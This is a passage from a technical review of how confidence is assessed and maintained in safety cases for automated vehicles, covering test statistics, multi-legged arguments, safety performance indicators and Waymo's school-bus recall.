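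None of these statements describes a curve of diminishing returns. Goodenough and colleagues do mention one in their 2012 review of earlier research, crediting Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright's 2007 paper with the idea that confidence grows quickly at first and eventually increases only marginally. But that paper mentions only preliminary results in which tests rapidly increase confidence, and it does not describe the increase slowing.

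The flattening does appear in two related papers. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) pointed out that when an assumption behind the tests is in doubt, further successes can raise confidence only so far. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) plots an assessor's doubt against the number of successful tests, and the curves level off. Goodenough and colleagues discuss the second paper in the same review, so they may have had its curves in mind.

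### Why each extra test adds less

The failure-free formula produces a curve of this shape. For the bumper sensor, it gives these levels of confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³:

| Tests without a failure | Confidence | Gain per 1,000 tests since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | – |
| 1,000 | 63% | 63 points |
| 3,000 | 95% | 16 points |
| 4,600 | 99% | 2.5 points |
| 6,900 | 99.9% | 0.4 points |

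The last 2,300 successful tests raise confidence by less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.9%, but they cut the remaining doubt from 1% to 0.1%. Every further 2,300 successes would divide that doubt by ten again. The gains therefore shrink if the assessor measures them in percentage points of confidence, but stay constant if the assessor measures the proportional reduction in doubt.

With the same uniform prior, the probability that the sensor misses the next object after n successes is 1/(n + 2). This falls by a third, from about 0.00022 after 4,600 successful tests to 0.00014 after 6,900. The tenfold drop in doubt is less significant than it sounds, because after 4,600 successes most of the remaining doubt is about whether the sensor falls just short of the target.

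Goodenough and colleagues do not say which pfd their 15,000 tests were meant to support. A pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would fit, since 15,000 successes give about 95% confidence that the pfd is below that value. Another 15,000 successes would reduce the remaining doubt from 5% to 0.25% but leave the Baconian count unchanged.

These answers conflict less than they seem to. In the Baconian method, the required level of confidence is part of the claim. If the assessor wanted 99.75% confidence instead of 95%, the developer would have to change the claim, and 15,000 successes would no longer eliminate the defeater. The method doesn't help choose between the two levels, though that choice determines how many tests the developer has to run.

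The formula has the opposite weakness, because it treats all tests as alike. The SEI researchers adapted the work of the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. As Graydon explains, Cohen distinguished statistical confidence, which grows with sample size, from a hypothesis's grade of support, which rises only when the hypothesis survives tests under new conditions. Repeating the sensor tests on the same dry tarmac would give the engineers a larger sample, but to raise the claim's grade of support, the sensor would have to pass tests under new conditions, such as in rain or with a child-sized dummy in dark clothing.

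A developer deciding whether to run the second 15,000 tests does not yet know whether the sensor will pass them. A sensor with a pfd of exactly 2 × 10⁻⁴ has a 5% chance of passing the first 15,000 by luck, but a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next 15,000. The extra tests could therefore be worth running even if the developer would get no credit for passing them.

### How a shared assumption limits confidence

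All these figures assume that the tests represent what the sensor will meet in service. If the engineers used only cardboard boxes and upright dummies, that assumption might be false, and it would be false for every test at once. Let r be the probability that the tests are representative, judged after seeing the results. Let c be the assessor's confidence in the claim if they are, and b the confidence if they are not. Overall confidence is then

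r × c + (1 − r) × b

Suppose r is 0.95 and b is 0.3. Even if endless successful tests raised c to 1, overall confidence could not exceed 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 96.5%. In the same way, doubt about the simulator limits what simulated tests can show.

This changes which evidence is worth collecting. After 4,600 successes, c is 99% and overall confidence is 95.5%. Another 2,300 successes would raise overall confidence to 96.4%, which is almost the limit. If the engineers instead compared their test objects with a record of what shuttles actually encounter, and this halved the doubt about representativeness, overall confidence would rise to 97.3% and the limit to 98.25% without any more tests.

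Bloomfield and Littlewood assume, more cautiously, that the claim is false whenever the assumption behind the tests is false. In their example, 4,603 successes would leave 1% doubt if the tests were certain to be sound. With only 99% confidence that they are sound, the doubt rises to about 2%.

The assessor has to judge r after seeing the results because very good results can cast doubt on the tests. Littlewood and Wright give a numerical example in which an imaginary expert is 99.6% confident that a system's pfd is below 10⁻³. After the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure, the expert's confidence falls to 66.8%.

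The expert's earlier beliefs explain this. They implied a probability of failure on demand of about 0.0004, so the expert would have expected about seven failures in that many tests. Seeing none raises the expert's doubt about the test oracle, which judges whether each test passed, from 0.6% to 47%. The expert also believes that a faulty oracle probably comes with a faulty specification, and that a system built to such a specification would be very unreliable.

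Littlewood and Wright found this example by searching numerically for strange results, and they leave open whether real experts hold such beliefs. Still, an assessor who sees a perfect record from a sensor known to be mediocre should wonder whether the logging works. The shuttle's engineers could cover the sensor during a few tests and see whether the log records the misses. Those tests might raise the assessor's confidence more than thousands of further successes would.

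### Adding a second line of argument

If the doubt lies in an assumption, the developer can add a second argument that does not depend on it. Engineers call each separate line of reasoning and evidence for the same claim an argument leg. One leg might use tests and the other a mathematical proof that the program matches its specification. In other cases, one leg is complex and the other deliberately simple, or two teams analyse the same evidence without talking to each other. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station had one leg about how well the developers had worked and another about the software they produced.

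Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate how much a second leg of the same kind could help. Let x be the doubt that the evidence would leave even if the assumptions were true, and z the probability that both legs rest on false assumptions. If two sound legs give no more confidence than one, the doubt about the claim is at most

x(1 − z) + z

Suppose x is 10% and each leg also has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption. One leg alone gives 81% confidence. If the two assumptions are always true or false together, z is 10% and the second leg adds nothing. Confidence rises to 85.5% if z is 5% and to 89.1% if z is 1%. Confidence can't exceed 90% in this calculation, because the second leg protects only against false assumptions.

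Combining legs of different kinds can give more confidence. With the same 10% figures and independent assumptions, a testing leg alone gives 81% confidence and a proof alone gives 90%, but together they give 98.1%. But the independence is hard to justify. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that a team that has misjudged how people will use the system may well have written the wrong specification too.

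Littlewood and Wright studied this dependence in more detail, using a Bayesian network in which a testing leg and a verification leg both depend on the specification. The verification leg is a proof that the program matches the specification, and the testing leg uses an oracle that may share the specification's mistakes. In one example, an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. After 4,602 successful tests and a successful proof, the doubt about the claim is 0.02% if the oracle would still be right when the specification is wrong. If the oracle would be wrong too, the doubt is 9.8%.

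The table gives the expert's confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³ in three other examples. In all three, the tests produced no failures and the proof succeeded.

| Result of combining the legs | Verification alone | Testing alone | Both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leg adds to the other | 88% | 88% | 95.5% |
| Testing adds almost nothing to verification | 67.02% | 70.76% | 67.03% |
| Verification lowers the confidence gained from testing | 96.59% | 99.96% | 96.71% |

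A favourable result from a second leg can lower confidence because it may be due to a flaw, such as a wrong specification. In the last example, the expert thinks that even a system with a correct specification has only about a 1% chance of being free of faults. The expert also thinks that a proof will almost never succeed against a correct specification if the program has faults, but will always succeed against an incorrect one. A successful proof therefore means either that the system is unexpectedly free of faults or that the specification is wrong. The expert's probability that the specification is wrong rises from 0.04% to 3.7%, which removes some of the confidence gained from the tests.

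Littlewood and Wright had expected a second argument to work like a backup system. If either of two shutdown systems can stop a reactor, the pair is at least as reliable as the better one, because installing the second does not change the first. The comparison fails because a second argument can change what the assessor believes about the first. They stress that the model is highly simplified, and some of the values behind the last example look unrealistic. They describe their results as largely neutral on whether the problem would arise with real experts.

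They also ask whether a company with a fixed budget should pay for a proof and some tests or spend everything on a larger test, but do not claim to have an answer. The calculations suggest that, before paying for a second leg, the company should identify the assumption that most limits the first and check that the new leg does not depend on it. For example, a second team testing the bumper sensor with the same cardboard boxes would add very little.

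### Rules for when to stop

Even with well-chosen evidence, someone has to decide when there is enough. A British study group on computers in the nuclear industry proposed the rule that developers should be as confident as reasonably practicable. Bloomfield and colleagues defend it by arguing that doubt raises the average failure rate an assessor should expect. Tests and analysis can therefore reduce the assessed risk even if they lead to no change in the system. Under this rule, the shuttle company should run 2,300 more sensor tests if a machine can do them overnight, but perhaps not if they would take a year.

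Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest giving a system a modest safety rating at first and raising it after a period of operation, much as a new aircraft's early flights can justify later ones. The risk assessment would have to include the extra risk during that period.

The rule's weakness is the word "reasonably". The company can state the price of another trial to the nearest pound, but it may be doing little more than guessing how much confidence the trial would add. A manager who compares the two could easily stop testing too soon.

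Rushby recommends indefeasibility, a criterion that does not include cost. In Rushby's account, a case can be inadequate because the evidence for a claim is too weak or because the developers have overlooked a concern. The evidence for each claim has to pass a threshold, after which assessors treat the claim as settled. Developers also have to keep looking for overlooked concerns until they cannot imagine any new information that would change the decision. Once the sensor's dry-weather tests passed the threshold, the company could stop repeating them, but it would still have to answer an open question about rain.

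This is close to the SEI researchers' position and has the same limitation: nobody can check whether the search missed something. The rule also leaves open how high the evidence threshold should be.

Decision theorists use a third rule, the expected value of information. It compares the cost of a test with how much better the decision is likely to be once the result is known. Suppose a test never fails a good sensor. Its value is then

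P(claim is false) × P(test reveals this) × loss avoided

Suppose the shuttle company is 95% confident that its sensor is adequate. Launching with an inadequate sensor would cost £10 million on average in injuries and recalls, and cancelling the launch would cost £1 million. Without further evidence the company would launch, because its expected loss from launching is only £0.5 million. A rain trial would detect an inadequate sensor 80% of the time, and the company would then save £9 million by cancelling. The trial is therefore worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £9 million, or £360,000, and the company should run it if it costs less than that.

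If the sensor passes, the company's doubt falls to about 1%. An inadequate sensor that passed once would probably pass the same trial again, so suppose a repeat would catch only 10% of the inadequate sensors that passed the first. The repeat is then worth about £9,400. The company should spend its money on a different test or stop testing.

This rule is useful because it focuses on results that would change the decision. If the company would launch even after a failed rain trial, the trial has no value as a guide to that decision, however much it changes anyone's confidence. A test that the system is very likely to pass can still be valuable if a failure would lead the company to change its plans and prevent a disaster.

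The calculation depends on whose losses it includes. The company pays for the trial, while pedestrians suffer most of the harm if the sensor fails. If the company counted only its own expected costs, at £2 million instead of £10 million, the rain trial would seem worth £40,000. A regulator should therefore insist that the calculation include harm to the public. The calculation also leaves out any danger that nobody has listed, so it works better for choosing the next test than for deciding that the case is finished. Indefeasibility suits that decision better, provided people other than the developers also search for overlooked concerns.

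### The weight of evidence

A confidence figure does not show how easily new evidence could change it. Suppose one sensor has failed once in 100 demands and another has failed 100 times in 10,000. Both have an observed failure rate of 1%. If each fails on its next demand, the first sensor's rate almost doubles to 1.98%, while the second's rises only to 1.01%.

The economist John Maynard Keynes called this other quantity the weight of evidence. Grigorova and Maibaum, in *On the Necessity of Evaluating Safety Evidence Weight*, quote his description of it as a balance between relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance. Both favourable and unfavourable evidence increase this weight. Many people instead use "weight" to mean how strongly evidence favours a claim over its alternatives, which is what Good's measure expresses. A failed rain trial would score negatively on Good's measure but add to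 Keynes's weight, because the company would know more about the sensor.

Grigorova and Maibaum want assessors to report this weight alongside other measures of confidence. They think it depends on how many relevant tests the developer has performed and how many remain, and that the Baconian approach is the best way to model it. The tests should also be varied. An assessor can learn a lot about how a system performs on dry days from ten thousand demands in dry weather, but nothing new about how it performs in rain.

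Reporting both confidence and weight would help an assessor decide what to ask for. If confidence is high but weight is low, a new kind of test could easily change the verdict, so it is too early to stop testing. If confidence is low and weight is high, more testing is unlikely to establish the claim, and the company should improve the sensor instead.

The weight of the evidence is hard to measure. Grigorova and Maibaum themselves note that Baconian grades have no natural unit and that comparisons between them are usually not meaningful. The number of tests that remain also depends on who writes the list. A developer who never thought of rain would leave out the rain trial and overestimate the weight.

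### Resolved doubts and abandoned searches

In 2015 Goodenough defined confidence as "absence of doubt". But doubt can be absent because someone has investigated and removed it, or because nobody has raised it, and an assessor may feel equally sure in both cases.

When confidence stops rising, that doesn't show whether the tests have covered the conditions that matter. Once a bumper sensor's tests have brought confidence close to its limit, the next 10,000 successes on dry tarmac will barely change the judgement, whether or not the sensor works in rain. BlackBerry QNX's auditors were satisfied with six assurance cases in a row before the company itself searched for doubts and found what those cases had missed.

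Agreement among experts is not a reliable sign either. Three of the 12 experts whom Bloomfield and colleagues tested were doubters, and a small panel may agree only because it happens to include nobody like them. Even a large community can be wrong about how much it knows. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study which found that, for more than a century, physicists overestimated the accuracy of their measurements of constants such as the speed of light, although colleagues around the world were checking the results.

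An assessor can find out why a judgement has stopped changing by looking at the most recent attempts to change it. If the company has recently run several new kinds of test, any of which could have exposed a serious fault, and found nothing, the judgement has been properly tested. If the company has only repeated old tests since it set a launch date, the judgement may be stable because people stopped looking for faults.

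Bloomfield and colleagues recommend keeping a record of defeaters and the answers to them. If the record included the date of each doubt, who raised it and what kind of search produced it, an assessor could see whether outsiders were still finding serious problems when the company declared the case complete. Rushby also recommends reviewers with different points of view, since people who think alike tend to stop looking for problems at the same point.

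The company could estimate how many doubts it has missed with a method ecologists use to count animals. Two teams search for doubts independently and compare their lists. If one finds 20, the other finds 18 and 15 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 15, or 24. Together the teams have found 23, so about one is missing. If only 6 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60, and about 28 would be missing.

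The estimate is less reliable when the teams are less independent. Teams with the same training will tend to find the same doubts, which makes their lists look more complete than they are. If both teams assume that people near the shuttle are standing up, neither will list the risk of a child bending down in front of the bumper, and the estimate will be too low.

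## Keeping the argument valid after deployment

An assessor approves a system as it is on the day of the decision. After that, the software, the roads and what people know about the evidence can all change while the safety case stays the same. The operator therefore has to notice these changes, find the claims they affect and decide whether the vehicles can keep running while it reviews those claims.

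### How a sound case becomes unsound

Test results from one software release may not apply to the next, and a wider operational design domain (ODD) adds situations that the original evidence did not cover. A car that leaves city streets for motorways, for example, will meet construction zones at high speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six occasions in April 2026 when its driverless cars drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started to return to motorways on 25 June.

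Conditions can also change within the same area. According to another NHTSA recall notice, Waymo's cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. The company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

Even when the vehicle and the road stay the same, people sometimes learn that the evidence was bad. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a project team that discovered, after issuing its safety case, that some test equipment had been out of calibration, which put every test that had used it in doubt.

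*Toward a Safety Argumentation Lifecycle for Automated Vehicles* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2025) treats maintaining the safety argument as a separate phase that begins at deployment. In this phase, the company monitors the current argument and revises it whenever field data or new knowledge undermines a claim.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 requires developers to watch for such problems with safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, which developers attach to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, they must treat the claim as violated. To check the claim that the shuttle stops within 6 metres, the company could log every emergency stop. A stop of 6.4 metres would reopen that claim and any higher claim that depends on it.

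According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), engineers have to collect violations of the indicators reliably, find the cause of each one and respond before anyone gets hurt. They can lower the vehicles' speed, close off part of the operating area or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. They may also need to change the software, the safety case or the indicators. A larger fleet leaves less time for all this because more vehicles meet the same dangerous situation each day.

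Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators measure things that tend to come before harm, such as unexpected activations of a backup system. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give an example of a leading indicator for an automated car that has to recognise motorway construction zones. In tests before deployment, the car's detector found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones (95.66%). For each camera frame in a driving simulator, the indicator divides the number of cones the detector missed by the number present within a set distance. The frame counts as a violation if the result exceeds a threshold.

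Suppose the threshold is 20% and five cones are in range, so one missed cone is acceptable but two are a violation. If the detector still misses 4.34% of cones, as it did in testing, and the misses are independent, it will miss at least two of the five in about 1.7% of frames. At ten frames a second, that is a violation every six seconds on average, even though the detector has not become worse. The engineers therefore also need a limit on the number of violations in, say, 1,000 frames. The unchanged detector would average 17, while one that missed 10% of cones would average 81, so a limit of 40 would separate them well. Real violations cluster, because a cone that is hard to see in one frame is usually hard to see in the next, so the engineers would have to use a longer period or a different limit.

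The simulator has an exact record of where every cone is, but there is no such record for a real road. On the road, the company would need another way to count the cones, such as a second sensor or people who label recorded images. If it used the car's own detector, the indicator would miss the same cones as the car.

### Confidence that rises and falls

An indicator on its own shows only whether a measurement has crossed a threshold. In a dynamic assurance case, developers feed live data from development or operation into the argument so they can reassess their confidence in the current version. Diemert designed Certus, the method with nine named levels of belief, so that a claim's level can depend on an indicator's value.

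*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) applies this idea to software that reconfigures itself while running, for example in an underwater vehicle. The developers write part of the argument in advance and leave placeholders for evidence. After each reconfiguration, the software fills these with evidence that the new configuration meets its requirements. Auditors can inspect past and present versions of the case, and human operators can use it to approve major changes. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) connect indicators to the risk assessment behind a safety case, using an autonomously taxiing aircraft as their example. Engineers can then revise the estimated risk based on what they measure.

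If developers update confidence simply by adding new results to old ones, a large original test can hide a new problem. With the uniform prior, the cone detector's test record gives an expected success rate of

(2,334 + 1) / (2,440 + 2) = 95.6%

If the next 100 observations were all failures, the expected rate would fall only to 91.9%, although something would clearly have gone wrong. Herd and Heinemann therefore deliberately depart from ordinary Bayesian updating and use a rule under which confidence grows gradually while there are no violations but drops at once when one occurs. An assessor can use the result as an alarm but should not read it as the probability that the claim is true.

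*Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) rates confidence that a doubt has been resolved as unknown, low, moderate or high, instead of using numbers. The case's author writes down which evidence would justify each level, including evidence that does not exist yet. For a small sorting program, code inspection and unit tests might justify moderate confidence that it has no defects, and adding a formal proof would raise this to high.

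Their main example comes from air traffic control, where each aircraft in an airspace should have its own identifying code. If two aircraft share a code, a controller's screen might show one aircraft's altitude against the other. Duplicates are not especially rare, so the claim is that none lasts longer than a tolerable number of seconds. In outline, the argument is:

- Claim: Codes are unique over any interval longer than the tolerable one.
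  - Doubt: An aircraft may arrive with a code that is already in use.
    - Claim: The system detects the duplicate in time.
      - Evidence: Software tests.
      - Evidence: Historical field data.
      - Evidence: Simulation results.
        - Doubt: The simulation may not match the real system. (Open)
        - Doubt: The simulations may cover too few conditions.
          - Evidence: The simulation scripts come from real operations.
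          - Evidence: The scripts cover the known hazardous scenarios. (Unavailable)
    - Claim: Controllers and pilots resolve the duplicate in time. (Undeveloped)
  - Doubt: Controllers and pilots may misunderstand each other.

Under the paper's rules, scripts from real operations justify at most low confidence that the simulations cover enough conditions. Confidence would be high if an analysis also showed that the scripts covered the known hazardous scenarios. Without that analysis, confidence that the system detects duplicates in time is also too low, so the doubt about arriving aircraft remains.

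Once the analysis is available, engineers can raise their confidence on that point without rewriting the argument. The top claim would still need more support, because nobody has shown that the simulation matches the real system or that people resolve duplicates quickly enough. New evidence can also lower confidence, such as field reports of duplicates that the system missed.

Writing the rules in advance makes it harder for a company to decide later that a missing analysis didn't matter. But the author still has to judge how much doubt about the evidence is tolerable at each level. Diemert and colleagues say researchers are still working on a formal way to combine different levels of confidence.

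### Finding what the top claim depends on most

Engineers who maintain a large case cannot recheck everything after every change. A sensitivity analysis helps them decide what to recheck. They vary their confidence in one element, recalculate confidence in the top claim and see how much it changes.

Hobbs and colleagues start with an algorithm that has two independent items of evidence, a formal proof and a set of tests. Let x be confidence in an item and v the strength of its support if it is correct. With no other reason to believe the claim, confidence in the algorithm is

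1 − (1 − x₁v₁)(1 − x₂v₂)

Nobody has checked the proof yet, so x is 50%, but a correct proof would fully establish the claim, so v is 100%. For the tests, x is 90% but v is only 17%, because no finite set of tests could cover everything the algorithm might do. Overall confidence is about 58%. Perfect confidence in the test results would raise it by less than one percentage point, while 90% confidence in the proof would raise it to 92%. The engineers should therefore get an expert to review the proof.

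This analysis changes one element at a time, so it misses weaknesses that several branches share. For example, the same engineer may have approved reports in several branches, or the same instrument may have produced them. Hobbs and colleagues therefore label each item of evidence with details such as its author, approver, equipment and time of approval. A program can then reduce confidence in everything that a given person or instrument affected.

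They tried this on a realistic but artificial case for a railway system that controls a train's speed. The argument had 105 elements, 42 of them items of evidence. The program flagged that an engineer called Jane Green had approved a 29-page verification report less than three hours after its submission, which seemed too fast for a full review. It then searched for Green's other approvals, which covered almost all the verification reports. Doubting all of them reduced confidence in the top claim by 67.68%, which would take a confidence of 90%, for example, down to 29%.

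The result shows that the project depends heavily on Green's work, not that Green is a careless reviewer. A second reviewer should therefore check some of that work before the system enters service. If an instrument turned out to be faulty after deployment, the company could use the same labels to quickly find every claim that relied on it.

The method has been tried only on this one example, and the size of the drop depends on how much doubt the analyst assigns to each approval. People can also evade the check on review times. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a reviewer who leaves a report unread for a couple of days before approving it. Adding the labels by hand was tedious, though a company could take most of them from its document control system.

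### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Driverless cars have passed stopped school buses, a well-documented case of a claim that failed in service. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that stopped them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

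The recall report does not include Waymo's safety argument. The following is a reconstruction of what such an argument would need, not the company's own wording:

- Claim: The car does not pass a stopped school bus while its signals are active.
  - Claim: The car recognises the bus and its signals.
  - Claim: The car stops in time.
  - Claim: The car stays stopped until the signals end.
    - Assumption: No other driving rule makes the car move first.

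The August release made the assumption false, and the claim that the car stays stopped no longer held. The feature for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before, so that feature and the new predictions could each have passed separate tests.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The company later identified this as the first known case. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the Atlanta car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off.

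On 30 October, Waymo decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule. All 3,067 affected cars had received it by 17 November, and the company decided on 2 December to file a formal recall. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The cars drove about 2 million miles a week, so they covered roughly 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known event and the end of the update. An indicator that counted collisions would have stayed at zero throughout. The rate at which cars passed school buses was a much better indicator, although the decision to issue a fix still came more than five weeks after the first event.

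Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when students travel to and from school. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company refused and said it believed its fixes were sufficient. A pause would have protected students while the company gathered evidence for that belief.

On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car had stopped and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. This defeats the reconstructed argument's claim that the car recognises the bus and its signals, because recognition partly depended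 on the worker. A fix for the car's driving priorities would not have prevented the mistake.

It is still unclear whether the fix worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents.

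Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that period was also much longer, so the fix may still have reduced their rate. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 20 in the 50 weeks after it. Two thirds of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by nearly two thirds. A claim that the cars do not pass stopped school buses would still be false.

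Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the first known event did not lead to a citation either.

The wording of the top claim also matters. School Bus Fleet reports thousands of violations around Austin's school buses in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers. If the rates were compared per mile, Waymo's cars might therefore satisfy a claim that they pass school buses less often than people do. They would still fail a claim that they behave like a careful and competent driver, who would wait for the bus.

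### Late warnings and automatic updates

Indicators based on rare events give warnings too late. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and its safety case claims at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If an update tripled that rate, the company would wait an average of 17 weeks for the first fatal crash. Even then, it could not be sure that anything had changed, because a fleet that met the claim would have a 29% chance of at least one fatal crash in those 17 weeks.

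Leading indicators can give earlier warnings, but only if they predict harm. UL 4600 highly recommends comparing their predictions with what later happens, though this is slow when crashes are rare. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can fail without its indicator crossing the threshold, and that a large case has too many claims to monitor them all. They propose checks on the indicators themselves. One is an alert when a crash happens without any earlier violation lower in the argument, though this would reveal the gap only after the crash.

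Adding indicators also creates work. If a company has 200 indicators and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, its engineers will have to investigate about two false alarms a week. They may be tempted to loosen the thresholds until the alarms stop. A change to a threshold therefore needs the same review as a change to the claim it protects.

Software can do some of the maintenance. *OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) turns the rules of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) into a form that a program can apply. If an assumption turns out to be false, the program can mark the claims that depend on it, but only where someone has recorded the connection. It can also list evidence more than 180 days old.

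Automatic updates can make a bad argument look current, because new results keep arriving for the claims it contains but not for the hazards it leaves out. A rule that raises confidence whenever there are no violations could make this worse. If an indicator cannot detect a certain kind of failure, it will never record one, and the rule would keep raising confidence in a claim that nobody had tested.

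Under the GSN rules that Momcilovic and colleagues encode, falsity spreads through an argument automatically but truth does not. Operators could apply the same principle to their vehicles by letting software mark a claim as doubtful and restrict driving immediately, but requiring a person to review the argument before reinstating the claim or lifting the restriction. Operators would also need to search regularly for hazards that no claim or indicator covers, since no alarm would alert them to these.
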